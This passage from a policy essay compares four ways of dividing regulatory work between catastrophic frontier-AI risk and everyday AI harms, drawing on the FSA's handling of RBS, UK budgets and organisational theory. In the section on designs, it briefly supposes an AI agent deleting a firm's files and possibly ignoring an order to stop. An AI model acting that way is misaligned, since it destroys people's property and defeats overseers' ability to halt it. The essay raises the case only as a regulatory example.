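A regulator can quickly reassign staff in an emergency. Between the second half of 2007 and April 2008, FSA managers took people off the RBS team to deal with the wider market crisis, even though RBS was itself in growing danger. Staff who handle discrimination complaints would be at least as easy to reassign during an AI emergency.

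British spending gives the worry some support. In 2024 the government offered existing regulators £10 million to improve their ability to deal with AI. A parliamentary committee calculated that an equal split among the 14 regulators concerned would give each about £714,000, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee also noted that years of austerity had left regulators short of resources for their existing duties. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, puts its own budget at £66 million a year.

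The comparison is not quite fair, because the regulators also have general budgets and testing frontier models costs more than training a few lawyers to recognise biased software. Still, ministers were willing to spend much more on a new body for frontier models than on preparing existing regulators for AI. The figures don't show that the institute's money would otherwise have gone to those regulators.

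In February 2024 a House of Lords committee found that government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The committee wanted the government to give more attention to near-term security and societal risks, but also to promote AI's economic opportunities, so its concern was only partly for people harmed by AI. A year later the government removed bias from the institute's remit.

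A broader worry is that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did.

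This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument. People can evidently worry about both dangers, and advocates for one don't have to silence advocates for the other.

But a survey experiment can't show what happens inside an agency. People can start to worry about pathogens without worrying less about fraud, but an engineer can't spend the same hour on both. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage on ministers who decide budgets. And an agency can neglect a subject that its leaders consider important. The FSA's directors said they understood the importance of bank soundness, yet they gave it only one of 61 major discussions.

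### Four ways to divide the work

A government that wants to handle both catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms can choose from at least four designs, each of which guards against a different failure.

| Design | Main failure it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | Cases that fall between two offices | The more visible task takes the staff |
| One agency with protected divisions | Managers moving staff or money between tasks | Leaders may still attend to only one division |
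| Two agencies with shared services | One leadership neglecting a task, and paying twice for the same tools | Both agencies compete for the shared services |
| Full separation | One task displacing the other, and one mistake affecting both | Gaps, duplication and poor coordination |

A single agency is most useful when nobody knows at first what kind of incident has occurred. If an AI agent deletes a small firm's files, the firm needs compensation, and someone should also find out whether the agent ignored an order to stop. One office can do both without first deciding who is responsible for the case. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to argue more generally that competing missions make an agency's priorities less clear and harm its work, but that combining them can still be better than separating them if the tasks need coordination.

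Protected divisions keep that single office but stop its managers from treating all staff as one pool. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this. They found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that the employer can reward the first worker for results without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. An AI regulator could judge its complaints staff by how quickly and fairly they decide cases, and its frontier staff by expert review of their work.

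In the invented regulator above, a rule that reserved 15 of the 40 hours for frontier oversight would leave 25 for complaints. Even with the highest weight on complaints, the public benefit would be about 19 instead of 12. But managers could not move those 15 hours to complaints if complaints suddenly doubled. To protect work on everyday harms as well, the agency would need a similar minimum for complaints, leaving it even less flexible in an emergency.

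Dividing an agency internally is only a partial solution. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating conflicting missions within an organisation can lead to neglected goals or failures of coordination. The agency can also assign a company to the wrong division. The FSA had separate retail and wholesale units and put RBS in the retail one because the bank had so many British customers. This made it easier to overlook the risks in RBS's international investment banking. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assigning a company that trains frontier models to its consumer division because the company also sells a popular chatbot.

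Divisions with their own budgets still share a chief executive and a board. The FSA planned two sub-boards to deal with this, but the plan never came into effect, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

Two agencies with shared services would each have their own leaders and budget, but they could use one reporting form, one secure computing centre and one set of agreements with AI companies. This would keep much of the saving from economies of scope, but conflicts over resources would move down to the managers of the shared services. If a shared laboratory has ten engineers and both agencies want them in the same week, its managers would have to decide which agency waits, and they may favour the one whose requests are easier to finish. A contract that guarantees each agency a minimum amount of time would help, but it would leave some capacity idle.

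Under full separation, each task has leaders who can't use another task as an excuse for neglecting it. Each agency may also catch the other's mistakes, such as trusting a company too much. Biber gives the well-known example of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress broke it up and gave safety to a new commission.

But promoting an industry and regulating it are directly opposed, whereas compensating a rejected tenant does not increase the danger from a pathogen. Handling complaints and overseeing frontier AI conflict mainly over staff and attention, and a protected budget can deal with much of that. Biber also doubted that splitting agencies would often work, because many tasks overlap. He thought it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they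 would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would have the same conflicting goals.

Biber suggested a remedy that a government could add to any design with more than one agency. It could have one agency monitor another by commenting on its decisions or blocking them. For instance, US agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service so that their projects don't drive endangered species to extinction. Similarly, an equality regulator could have the right to comment publicly on a frontier agency's plans, and the frontier agency could have the right to see any complaint about an AI agent that ignored instructions. A power to block decisions would be stronger, but Biber warned that it would also bring more delay and lawsuits.
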